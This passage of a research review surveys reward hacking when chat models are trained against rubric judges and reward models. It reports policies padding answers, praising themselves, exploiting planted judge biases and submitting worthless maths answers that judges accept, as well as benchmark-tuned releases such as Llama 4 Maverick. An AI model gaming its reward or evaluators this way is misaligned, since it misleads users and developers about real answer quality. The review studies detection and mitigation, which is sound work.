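Training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half. A parent who wrote only that their baby had a fever got an answer of nearly 11,000 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when all of them were met recovered about a third of the loss, because the policy could no longer make up for a missing key decision with easy points elsewhere. But every trained model still scored well below the untrained one, so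 the way the verdicts are combined is only part of the problem.

The same study tested the reward before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changes it. Training on this reward therefore strongly favors answers that mention more things, even if they leave out the main advice.

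The reversal doesn't occur everywhere. When DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna compared answers without a rubric, both nearly always preferred the trained policy in writing and leaned towards it in dialogue. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90%. Because strong judges can disagree this much about the same answers, a conclusion based on one reference judge needs a check with another.

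### A stopping signal without a second judge

Running three large models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. Then they measure how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

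gap = average of (log probability per token without the rubric − log probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric the way it would with it. This works because the policy can already follow a rubric quite well. Before training, the panel scored the policy's medical answers at 0.75 when the policy was shown the rubric and 0.25 when it wasn't.

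In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak judges' own scores rose until the end or nearly so, and couldn't be used to decide when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score across three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training judge's score.

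These savings are small. More fundamentally, the signal measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

### Planted biases

With a real judge, researchers have to infer what the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding a bias of their own. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is:

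reward = ordinary rubric score + α × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the judge model, given a second prompt, finds a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers train the policy on the sum of the bonus and the ordinary score, and also track the ordinary score separately. The ordinary score lacks the planted bias but keeps any bias the judge model already had.

They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, with α at 0.5, and planted one bias in each run. A policy counts as exploiting the bias once the total has pulled away from the ordinary score and the feature has become common among its top-scoring answers. These are the training steps at which that happened:

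| Feature that earns the bonus | Instruction-following prompts | Medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed structure | 301 | Not exploited |

The timing of exploitation seems to depend on whether good answers already contain the feature. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. For the instruction-following prompts, the ratio was 1.09 for the chosen words, 0.86 for the structure and 0.53 for self-praise, which is the order in which the policies exploited them. The order also matches on the medical prompts. If good answers already contain a feature, ordinary training makes it more common, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. The pattern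 is suggestive at best, because each dataset has only three exploited biases.

After that, habits that are easier for the model to produce spread faster. When the researchers directly asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the fixed structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The fixed structure also spread much more slowly during training.

The self-praise run on instruction-following prompts matters most for chat benchmarks:

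| Model | IFBench (instruction following) | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |

Instruction following fell by eight points while the Arena-Hard score stayed almost the same. Anyone who relied on Arena-Hard alone would have missed the drop and might have picked this model over the one from the clean run. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's LLM judge favors the style the policy learned. But Arena-Hard also tests different skills, and a gap of two points may be noise. Arena-Hard did fall in the medical run with the same bonus, to 8.5, and HealthBench fell from 42.8 to 36.1.

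Someone without a reference score can sometimes find the exploit by comparing early and late answers. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that is given the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the planted bonus. It detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimate of the timing was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that looked at each checkpoint separately missed three of the six, since a single answer with a polite ending doesn't look suspicious. But each run had only one strong bias to find, while real judges have many weaker ones.

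### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang and colleagues argue that a policy can exploit a rubric partly because meeting the same criteria earns reward at every step. Their training data also contains many generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn credit wherever that criterion appears, whatever the answer's content.

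The proposed remedy, Rubric Dropout, randomly selects about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each training step and leaves them out of the reward. Within a step, the reward uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt, because GRPO compares those answers with one another. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging.

Suppose an answer beats the others only because of its bulleted summary. If half the criteria drop out at each step, it has no advantage in about half of the steps. An answer that is better on ten criteria keeps most of its lead nearly every time. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick unreliable and has less effect on broad improvements. On average, dropout leaves the relative advantages unchanged before GRPO rescales them, so any benefit must come from this added noise. Yang and colleagues offer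 this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

The table gives the reference judge's scores for the policies with 8 billion parameters. The late average covers steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

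In the medical run without dropout, the reference score peaked near step 240 and then fell while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, widening the gap between the judges from 29 points to 44. The reference score fell much more steeply in the science run. By the end of that run, every answer reached the length limit, and answers that stop mid-sentence may have contributed to the lower score.

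Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. The peaks were about the same, so a developer with a reference judge could keep the best checkpoint instead. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't check often. In medicine, 60% dropout was too much, and the late average was 27.7, slightly below the run without dropout.

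The largest late gains were 7 points in science and 3 in medicine, but the gain in medicine may be due to chance. It comes from a policy with 4 billion parameters that averaged 26.2 with 50% dropout and 23.2 without it. A repeat of the dropout run with the same settings, reported in an appendix, averaged only 23.1. Nearly all the other results come from single runs. The gains in science are more convincing because they appear at all three policy sizes and with both dropout rates.

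A variant called Block Dropout removes criteria with similar wording together. If three criteria all reward clear structure, dropping each independently with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so the policy usually still gets credit for structure. Block Dropout treats them as one block and removes all three half the time. It raised the late reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8 again comes from the repeat runs of the medical policy with 4 billion parameters. In the earlier runs of that policy, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

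In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tested Rubric Dropout on chat. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and measured progress on version 2 of Arena-Hard. Without dropout, the win rate rose from 61.8% to 70.8%, then fell to a late average of 67.4% while the rubric score kept rising. The Arena-Hard win rate did not fall in CHERRL's self-praise run. Even with the decline, the policy finished above its starting point. Dropout raised the late average by 1.3 points at a rate of 30% and by 2.1 points at 50%.

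Xia and colleagues trace the decline to qualities that carry little weight in the rubrics. As the total score rose, the score on conciseness criteria fell, and answers to the Arena-Hard prompts grew by 38% between steps 400 and 600. Their method sorts the criteria into five areas, such as factual reliability and communication style, compares the answers within each area, and gives every area equal weight regardless of how many criteria it contains. This raised the late average to 72.5% and made answers shorter than in the ordinary run. But they got a higher score, 77.1%, by replacing the rubric with a general reward model. Some of that lead could come from preferences that the reward model shares with Arena-Hard's judge rather than from better answers, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

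### Which flaw a policy finds first

Tests of a judge usually reveal several weaknesses, and a developer would like to know which one will matter in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this from two numbers that they measure before training starts:

exposure = how often the policy produces the flaw × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose a judge accepts one kind of worthless answer 90% of the time, but the policy writes it in only 0.2% of its answers. With 256 answers per training step, that kind earns a reward about once every two steps. A second kind, which the judge accepts only 30% of the time but which makes up 4% of answers, earns about three rewards per step. The policy should learn the second kind first, even though the judge rejects it much more reliably.

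The researchers tested this on mathematics problems, where the judge compares the policy's answer with a known result and a program can check the judge's verdicts. The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote any of the 14 kinds of worthless answer in the study, so they fine-tuned it on a mixture of its own correct answers and worthless ones. They varied the share of each kind so that the most common kinds weren't always the ones the judge accepted most often.

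The policy began to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. The worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in these runs, which is unrealistically high. In six further runs they made up less than 4%, and exposure again predicted the first flaw every time.

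A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of test cases and the model it came from on 93.3%, yet policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept two of the worthless answers.

Models began exploiting the judge only on hard problems. Most honest attempts at these fail, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts is one of the few in its GRPO group to earn a reward. Its advantage is about 2.6 times as large as it would be on an easy problem, where most of the other answers earn a reward too.

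Exposure predicts only which flaw takes over first. In several runs another flaw later took over, always one that the judge accepted more often. Once most answers to a prompt contain the first flaw, those answers no longer score much above the average, so a flaw with a higher acceptance rate can spread if the policy still produces it occasionally. Fixing the first weakness may also just lead the policy to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that had taken over in an earlier run, the policy exploited a different one only 10 to 20 steps later than in that run.

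The judge in these experiments only accepts or rejects worthless attempts, while a chat judge grades or compares real ones. If the same rule applies to chat, it would help explain why length and formatting are such common exploits. Chat models already write many long answers and bulleted lists, so a judge with even a slight preference for them would reward them from the first training step. The rule would also fit the two planted biases in CHERRL that no policy exploited, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the rarity of those features in the policy's answers.

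## What published gains on chat benchmarks show

Most papers on chat training report gains on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 but have no reference judge, so a gain could come from better answers or from habits that the reward model and the benchmark's judge both score highly. Other results in the same paper often help distinguish the two.

### A small model that passes GPT-4o

Bhaskar and colleagues report some of the largest gains. They tested whether a model chats better if it reasons before answering, as models trained on mathematics do. For their best model, they first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 6,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, each preceded by a simulated plan. They then trained it with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from WildChat, which also supplied WildBench's tasks. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored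 them without access to the reasoning.

They also trained a matched model without reasoning. It had the same prompts, the same reward model and Gemini answers without the plan. These are the scores before and after reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | With reasoning: before | With reasoning: after | Without reasoning: before | Without reasoning: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 14.3 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 42.0 |
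| AlpacaEval 2 | 34.5 | 58.7 | 33.5 | 45.6 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 9.5 | 22.9 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| PopQA (facts) | 32.5 | 34.0 | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 70.6 | 70.0 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 24.8 | 22.1 | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.3 | 57.1 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| MATH-500 | 40.6 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 50.6 |

LLM judges score the first three benchmarks, and the other five have answers that a program can check. For AlpacaEval 2, the researchers replaced the usual judge with GPT-4o and reported the length-controlled win rate. For Arena-Hard v2, they used GPT-4.1 as the judge, with style control. For WildBench, the judge compared each answer with one from GPT-4, and the researchers mention no adjustment for length. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, so a gain of 36 points there equals 18 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

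Much of the improvement came from training against the reward model, with or without reasoning. On WildBench, this training added 30 points without reasoning and 36 with it. Reasoning mattered more on AlpacaEval 2, where it raised the gain from 12 points to 24.

The final model scored higher than GPT-4o on WildBench (50.4 to 46.2) and AlpacaEval 2 (58.7 to 56.5) but lower on Arena-Hard v2 (22.9 to 32.1). The lead on AlpacaEval 2 is small enough to be chance. Self-preference can't explain it, because GPT-4o was the judge and would have favored its own answers. The comparison covers only chat and creative writing, so it doesn't show that the small model matches GPT-4o in knowledge or accuracy.

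### Better answers or better-liked answers

Several results suggest that the answers really improved. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 remained after correcting for length and style, and the model's general knowledge held steady. Its planning also changed sensibly. After training, it tended to list the user's constraints first, group ideas into themes and go back to revise earlier parts of the plan, whereas the fine-tuned model had mostly planned from start to finish.

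The rise in mathematics is weaker evidence than it looks, because it only recovered what fine-tuning had lost. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 45.2 on MATH-500 before any of this training, 40.6 after fine-tuning, and 45.2 again after reinforcement learning.

Other results suggest that the model also learned judges' preferences. Its IFEval score fell by 15 points, or about 80 of 541 questions. IFEval scores fell by between 6 and 20 points in seven of the eight GRPO runs that started from fine-tuned models. The researchers attribute this to the reward model, which has trouble detecting whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as avoiding commas. The decline on IFBench is only about eight of 294 prompts and could be chance.

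Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for signs of reward hacking in two models that they had trained from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Both wrote about 170 more words per answer after reinforcement learning. These are the other changes:

| Habit | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points per answer | +3.1 | +6.8 |
| Answers that end by offering to do more | +23 points | +18 points |
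| Answers that praise themselves | +22 points | +11 points |

AlpacaEval 2 doesn't correct for any of these habits, and Arena-Hard's style control corrects only for the bullet points. Self-praise may not lower a model's Arena-Hard score much, since CHERRL's self-praising policy kept its score there.

In another experiment, the researchers added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the reasoning model's answers contained it, compared with 19% for the model without reasoning, which caught up by step 100. Reasoning may therefore help a policy discover what its reward model scores highly, and some of the reasoning model's lead on chat benchmarks could come from this.

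In the paper's human evaluation, the researchers ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. The model with reasoning beat the one without it on 62% of prompts and beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on 60%. With so few prompts, either result could be due to chance.

More surprisingly, the human ranking put Llama 3.1 70B ahead of the small model without reasoning on 60% of prompts, although the small model had scored higher on all three chat benchmarks, including 33.2 to 16.3 on WildBench. This could be chance too, but it doesn't support the small model's lead with the LLM judges. The evaluation also didn't include the models from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that step improved the answers.

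The model probably learned to plan and cover a request better, but it also learned to praise its own work and became worse at following exact instructions. The chat gain most likely came from a mixture of these changes, and the paper's results can't show how much came from each.

### Do WildBench's checklists prevent reward hacking?

Bhaskar and colleagues describe WildBench as less susceptible to reward hacking than AlpacaEval 2 because its judge uses manually checked checklists. One of their experiments offers some support for this. When they replaced Skywork with a weaker reward model, ArmoRM, the reasoning model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 29.7 to 43.3, while its WildBench score fell from −1.6 to −5.9.

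The checklists may not explain this result, though. Arena-Hard v2 has no checklists, and its score rose only from 6.5 to 6.9 in the same experiment. Both benchmarks have harder prompts than AlpacaEval 2, which could explain the result equally well.

A checklist should help most against empty tricks such as praise and padding, which don't answer its questions. It offers less protection against long answers that try to cover everything, which is how the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics raised their scores. WildBench's judge also gives a single overall verdict, so style can still influence it. Bhaskar and colleagues' WildBench scores are the most exposed to this problem because they aren't adjusted for length.

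### When other abilities fall

A stronger reward model doesn't necessarily protect other abilities, though Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that it can raise chat scores while maintaining them. The reasoning model scored 22.8 on Arena-Hard v2 when trained with version 2 of the Skywork reward model, compared with 15.9 with version 1. But with version 2, its MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.1 before reinforcement learning to 47.7 after it. Not all other scores fell, as PopQA and IFBench rose by about three points each.

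*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* used version 2 of Skywork to train GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model. The model's score on Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts rose from 28.3 to 60.2, and its creative-writing score rose from 47.5 to 80.6. Its IFBench score fell from 53.0 to 40.1, a much larger drop than in Bhaskar and colleagues' main run and too large to be noise.

An earlier study found a similar pattern in mathematics. In *Thinking LLMs*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B with several rounds of DPO, using a judge to pick the best and worst of eight answers. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 24.9 to 48.4 without reasoning and to 52.5 with it. When they tested models from a related set of runs on school maths problems and asked for only the final number, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 51.3% without reasoning and fell further with it. But the original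 model had often written out its arithmetic despite the instruction, so some of the drop may reflect a change in how the models answered rather than a loss of mathematical ability.

Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, measured both sides of the trade-off throughout training. They compared DPO with their own method, MMPO, on four small models. For each checkpoint, they computed a length-controlled win rate against the model's own starting version, averaged over two judges, and the average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. These are the results for DPO, in percent:

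| Model | Most accurate checkpoint: accuracy | Most accurate checkpoint: win rate | Highest win rate: accuracy | Highest win rate: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 33.1 | 6.2 | 32.8 | 16.3 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 36.6 | 57.1 | 35.0 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7 | 46.6 | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2 | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.5 |

For every model, the checkpoint that judges liked best was less accurate than the most accurate checkpoint. This is partly built into the comparison, since no checkpoint can exceed the highest accuracy, so the size of the loss is more informative. It ranged from almost nothing to four points. For the 360-million-parameter model, MMPO reached a win rate of 67.5% with an accuracy of 36.5%, so most of the gain in win rate didn't require a loss of accuracy.

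The choice of reward affects which abilities improve. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had a large Qwen model write a checklist for each of 130,000 WildChat instructions. The same model then graded pairs of answers against the checklist, with help from small programs for items such as word counts. The researchers used the grades to choose pairs for DPO, and trained other models on pairs chosen by existing reward models:

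| Test | Before DPO | Pairs chosen by a Skywork reward model | Pairs chosen by checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 48.4 |
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| IFEval, loose | 75.0 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |

The paper's title is true of instruction following, but the reward model did better on both chat benchmarks. The loose version of IFEval cleans up each answer slightly before checking it. Training with the reward model lowered the strict score but not the loose one, so the policy may have been adding text or formatting around answers that otherwise obeyed the instruction. That can't be the whole problem, because the policy also met fewer of FollowBench's content constraints, 52.8%, down from 60.0% before training.

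Bhaskar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the two kinds of reward, but each method looks better on the tests that resemble its own reward. Starting from the same Qwen model, they used their reward model to train a model that scored 50.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.3 on WildBench, compared with 40.2 and 23.6 for the checklist-trained model. But their model scored 60.1 on IFEval, down from 71.5 for the original Qwen model.

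Checklists are also open to reward hacking. In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. In response, the researchers added one item to every checklist, asking whether the answer addresses the request directly and leaves out unnecessary information.

### Judges related to the training data

A score can also rise because the judge helped to produce the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for a judge's tendency to favour models trained on data from the judge or a related model. This differs from ordinary self-preference, in which a judge favours answers it wrote itself.

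Researchers fine-tuned three copies of Mistral 7B, each on 30,000 answers from a different model: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The same three models then judged the copies' answers to AlpacaEval 2's prompts. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers to the copy trained on Gemini's 55.1% of the time. Gemini, judging the same answers, preferred it only 36.8% of the time, so changing the judge reversed the winner.

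The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For the GPT-4o student, the average is 45.95%, and the 55.1% that GPT-4o gives it is 19.9% higher. For the Gemini student, the average is 54.05%, and the 63.2% that Gemini gives it is 16.9% higher. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%.

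The effect depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that supplied the data, and on how the student used the data. These scores are averages over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| Link between the judge and the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
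| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only picked the better answer in each pair, for DPO | 5.2% |

About half of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

These numbers show that two judges disagree, each favouring its own students, but not which judge is right. All the large scores involve Gemini, and all the results in the table come from the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. When GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, the average score was between −0.1% and 1.7%. The effect is real for GPT-4o and Gemini but may be much smaller for other pairs.

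Preference leakage probably explains little of Bhaskar and colleagues' gains. Gemini wrote their fine-tuning answers, while OpenAI's models judged AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2. Any benefit from those answers would have been present before reinforcement learning, so it can't account for the rise afterwards. Bhaskar and colleagues also repeated the process on the base Llama model with answers from GPT-4.1 mini, a close relative of Arena-Hard v2's judge. The final Arena-Hard v2 score was 17.5, compared to 15.9 when Gemini wrote the answers. Without reasoning, the two sources of data gave almost the same score.

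### Checks that would separate the explanations

Four checks would help show whether a gain reflects better answers. One is to have an unrelated model judge the same answers, because the gain should shrink if the policy has learned one judge's preferences. Another is to compare answers at equal length, which should shrink the gain if the policy has learned to write more. Blind human ratings show whether people share the judge's preference, and tests with fixed answers show whether other abilities suffered. Several papers from 2026 include one or two of these checks.

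*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares two policies on Arena-Hard v2, one trained with a new reward model and the other with a simpler version. Judges from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Moonshot preferred the first policy by an average margin of 12.9%, and its answers were shorter. The paper concludes that the gain came from quality. Answer length and a bias in one company's judge are unlikely explanations, but all four judges could still favor certain formatting or a confident tone.

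In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated 240 answers to prompts from the same WildChat subset that Bhaskar and colleagues used. It wasn't shown the rewards or which model had written each answer. When it rated one answer above another, the chat reward was also higher for that answer 74.8% of the time. The reward tended to be lower for longer answers, so this reward, at least, didn't favour length.

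*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) concludes from older studies, including one by Singhal and colleagues, that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF. Some later runs don't fit this conclusion. Wu and colleagues penalised length when choosing training pairs, and AlpacaEval 2 scores still doubled with little growth in length. In the GLM run, a method that gives extra credit to the shorter of the well-scored answers cut output by 32%, and the score on Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts was 59.3, compared with 60.2 without the cut. The output includes the model's reasoning, so the visible answers may have shrunk by less. The IFBench score, 39.0, was no better than in the uncut run, so length didn't cause the loss of instruction following.

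**Blind human ratings.** *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning, which Bhaskar and colleagues did not do. A majority of the human annotators preferred the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the original on 8.7%, with ties on the rest. A majority of the four LLM judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% and the original on 13.3%. The annotators called more ties than the LLM judges, but when they picked a winner, they favoured the trained policy as strongly. The test was small, and the annotators weren't experts, so they may have missed factual errors. It is still the most direct evidence here that training against an automatic judge can produce answers that people like better.

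Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human votes on a larger scale in *RSI Arena*. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model, and visitors compared the models without knowing which was which. Across the ten models, WildBench scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings. The agents then received the votes on their own models and trained for three more days. After an adjustment for style, the human ratings of eight models improved relative to a fixed reference model. Despite the close agreement across models, the changes in each model's rating had no clear relation to the changes in its benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.19). Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and the benchmark measure covered 12 tests of many kinds, not just chat.

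**Tests with fixed answers** are the easiest check to run, and they revealed the losses in instruction following in the Llama and GLM runs. They can also exaggerate a loss. In the second round of RSI Arena, one model's benchmark progress fell by 18 points, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring software could read. The sudden drop on MMLU-Redux with version 2 of Skywork could have a similar cause. Reading a sample of the failed answers would show whether the model had lost the knowledge or only changed how it presented it.

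## What human-vote leaderboards and released products show

Human judges avoid some of the weaknesses of model judges. A person who doesn't know which models wrote two answers can't favour a model family by name, and a trick that works on one reward model may not work on a reader. But people also like structured answers, and few check every fact before they vote. Companies can also train models on human votes, which can teach the models to exploit voters' mistakes.

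### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Visitors to Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, choose between two anonymous answers to their own request or declare a tie. Since visitors write the prompts, developers can't simply memorise a fixed test. But the prompts reflect who visits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

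A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, so two chat models can be ranked even if voters have never compared them directly. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51%. Models whose margins of error overlap can share a rank.

Arena also filters the votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, limiting very common prompts removes about 10% of votes, and another filter removes conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters remove careless or dishonest votes, but they don't correct for a preference that most voters share.

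### What voters reward

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measured the effect of style on human votes by applying style control, the correction Arena-Hard also uses, to the leaderboard. The fitted weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If the weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time.

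When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers presumably contain more lists, so the list term picked up some of the effect of length. These are some of the changes in rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
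| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had shared sixth place with much larger models but fell well below them. Claude 3 Opus rose mostly because of the control for formatting, which suggests that it had lost more votes for its plain text than for its short answers.

LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added tone and emojis. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each answer's tone on a five-step scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models, and tone matters much less in a regression that accounts for this. The weight was 0.029 for very positive tone and −0.026 for neutral tone, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis had almost no effect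 (−0.004).

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, found that longer answers won much more often on its own leaderboard. Users of its chat application occasionally see a second answer from another model and choose between the two. In *SEAL Showdown* (2025), an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Two thousand tokens is perhaps 1,500 words, so we can't infer much from these figures about answers of similar length. The figures also don't account for which models wrote the longer answers.

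Scale AI's style control adjusts rankings for length, Markdown and loading time. It moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth, and adjusting for length alone had the same effect. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale adjusted only for Markdown, because o3 often returned unformatted text. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that a factor missing from the regression could explain the preference instead.

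Scale's users differ from Arena's. Only 12.4% of their prompts are about coding, most users took part in three or fewer comparisons, and 89% have been to college. The preference for length and formatting therefore isn't limited to the enthusiasts who visit Arena.

### Bias or preference?

One could argue that none of this is bias, because if people like headings and detail, a model that provides them is better. A style can also suit the request. For example, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time on Arena, which Arena attributes to users who ask for that tone with requests such as "Roast me".

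The argument works best for things a reader can judge on the spot. Someone who picks the dinner plan with a shopping list knows whether they want one. It works less well when readers treat style as evidence of something they haven't checked. A voter who trusts the plan's prices more because of its neat headings is making a mistake, and might vote differently after checking the prices in a shop. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models rate deliberately flawed answers, and they report a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors.

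Votes alone can't show whether people prefer longer answers for their length or for their content. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and that some features, such as step-by-step reasoning, make an answer both better and longer. The edited answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested are better evidence on length, because the longer version was meant to add nothing else, and people chose it only a third of the time. Much of the preference for long answers on leaderboards is therefore probably a preference for what they contain. People still favored lists in the same test, so that looks more like a real preference.

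A vote also covers only one answer at one moment. A reader may enjoy a long, enthusiastic reply once but find the style tiresome by the tenth time that day, and the leaderboard would record only the first reaction.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised a high Arena score that a different version had earned. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta's entry ranked second, or fifth with style control. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena, as the organisation was then called, tested it.

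LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's reading of the rules didn't match what LMArena expected, and promised to change the rules.

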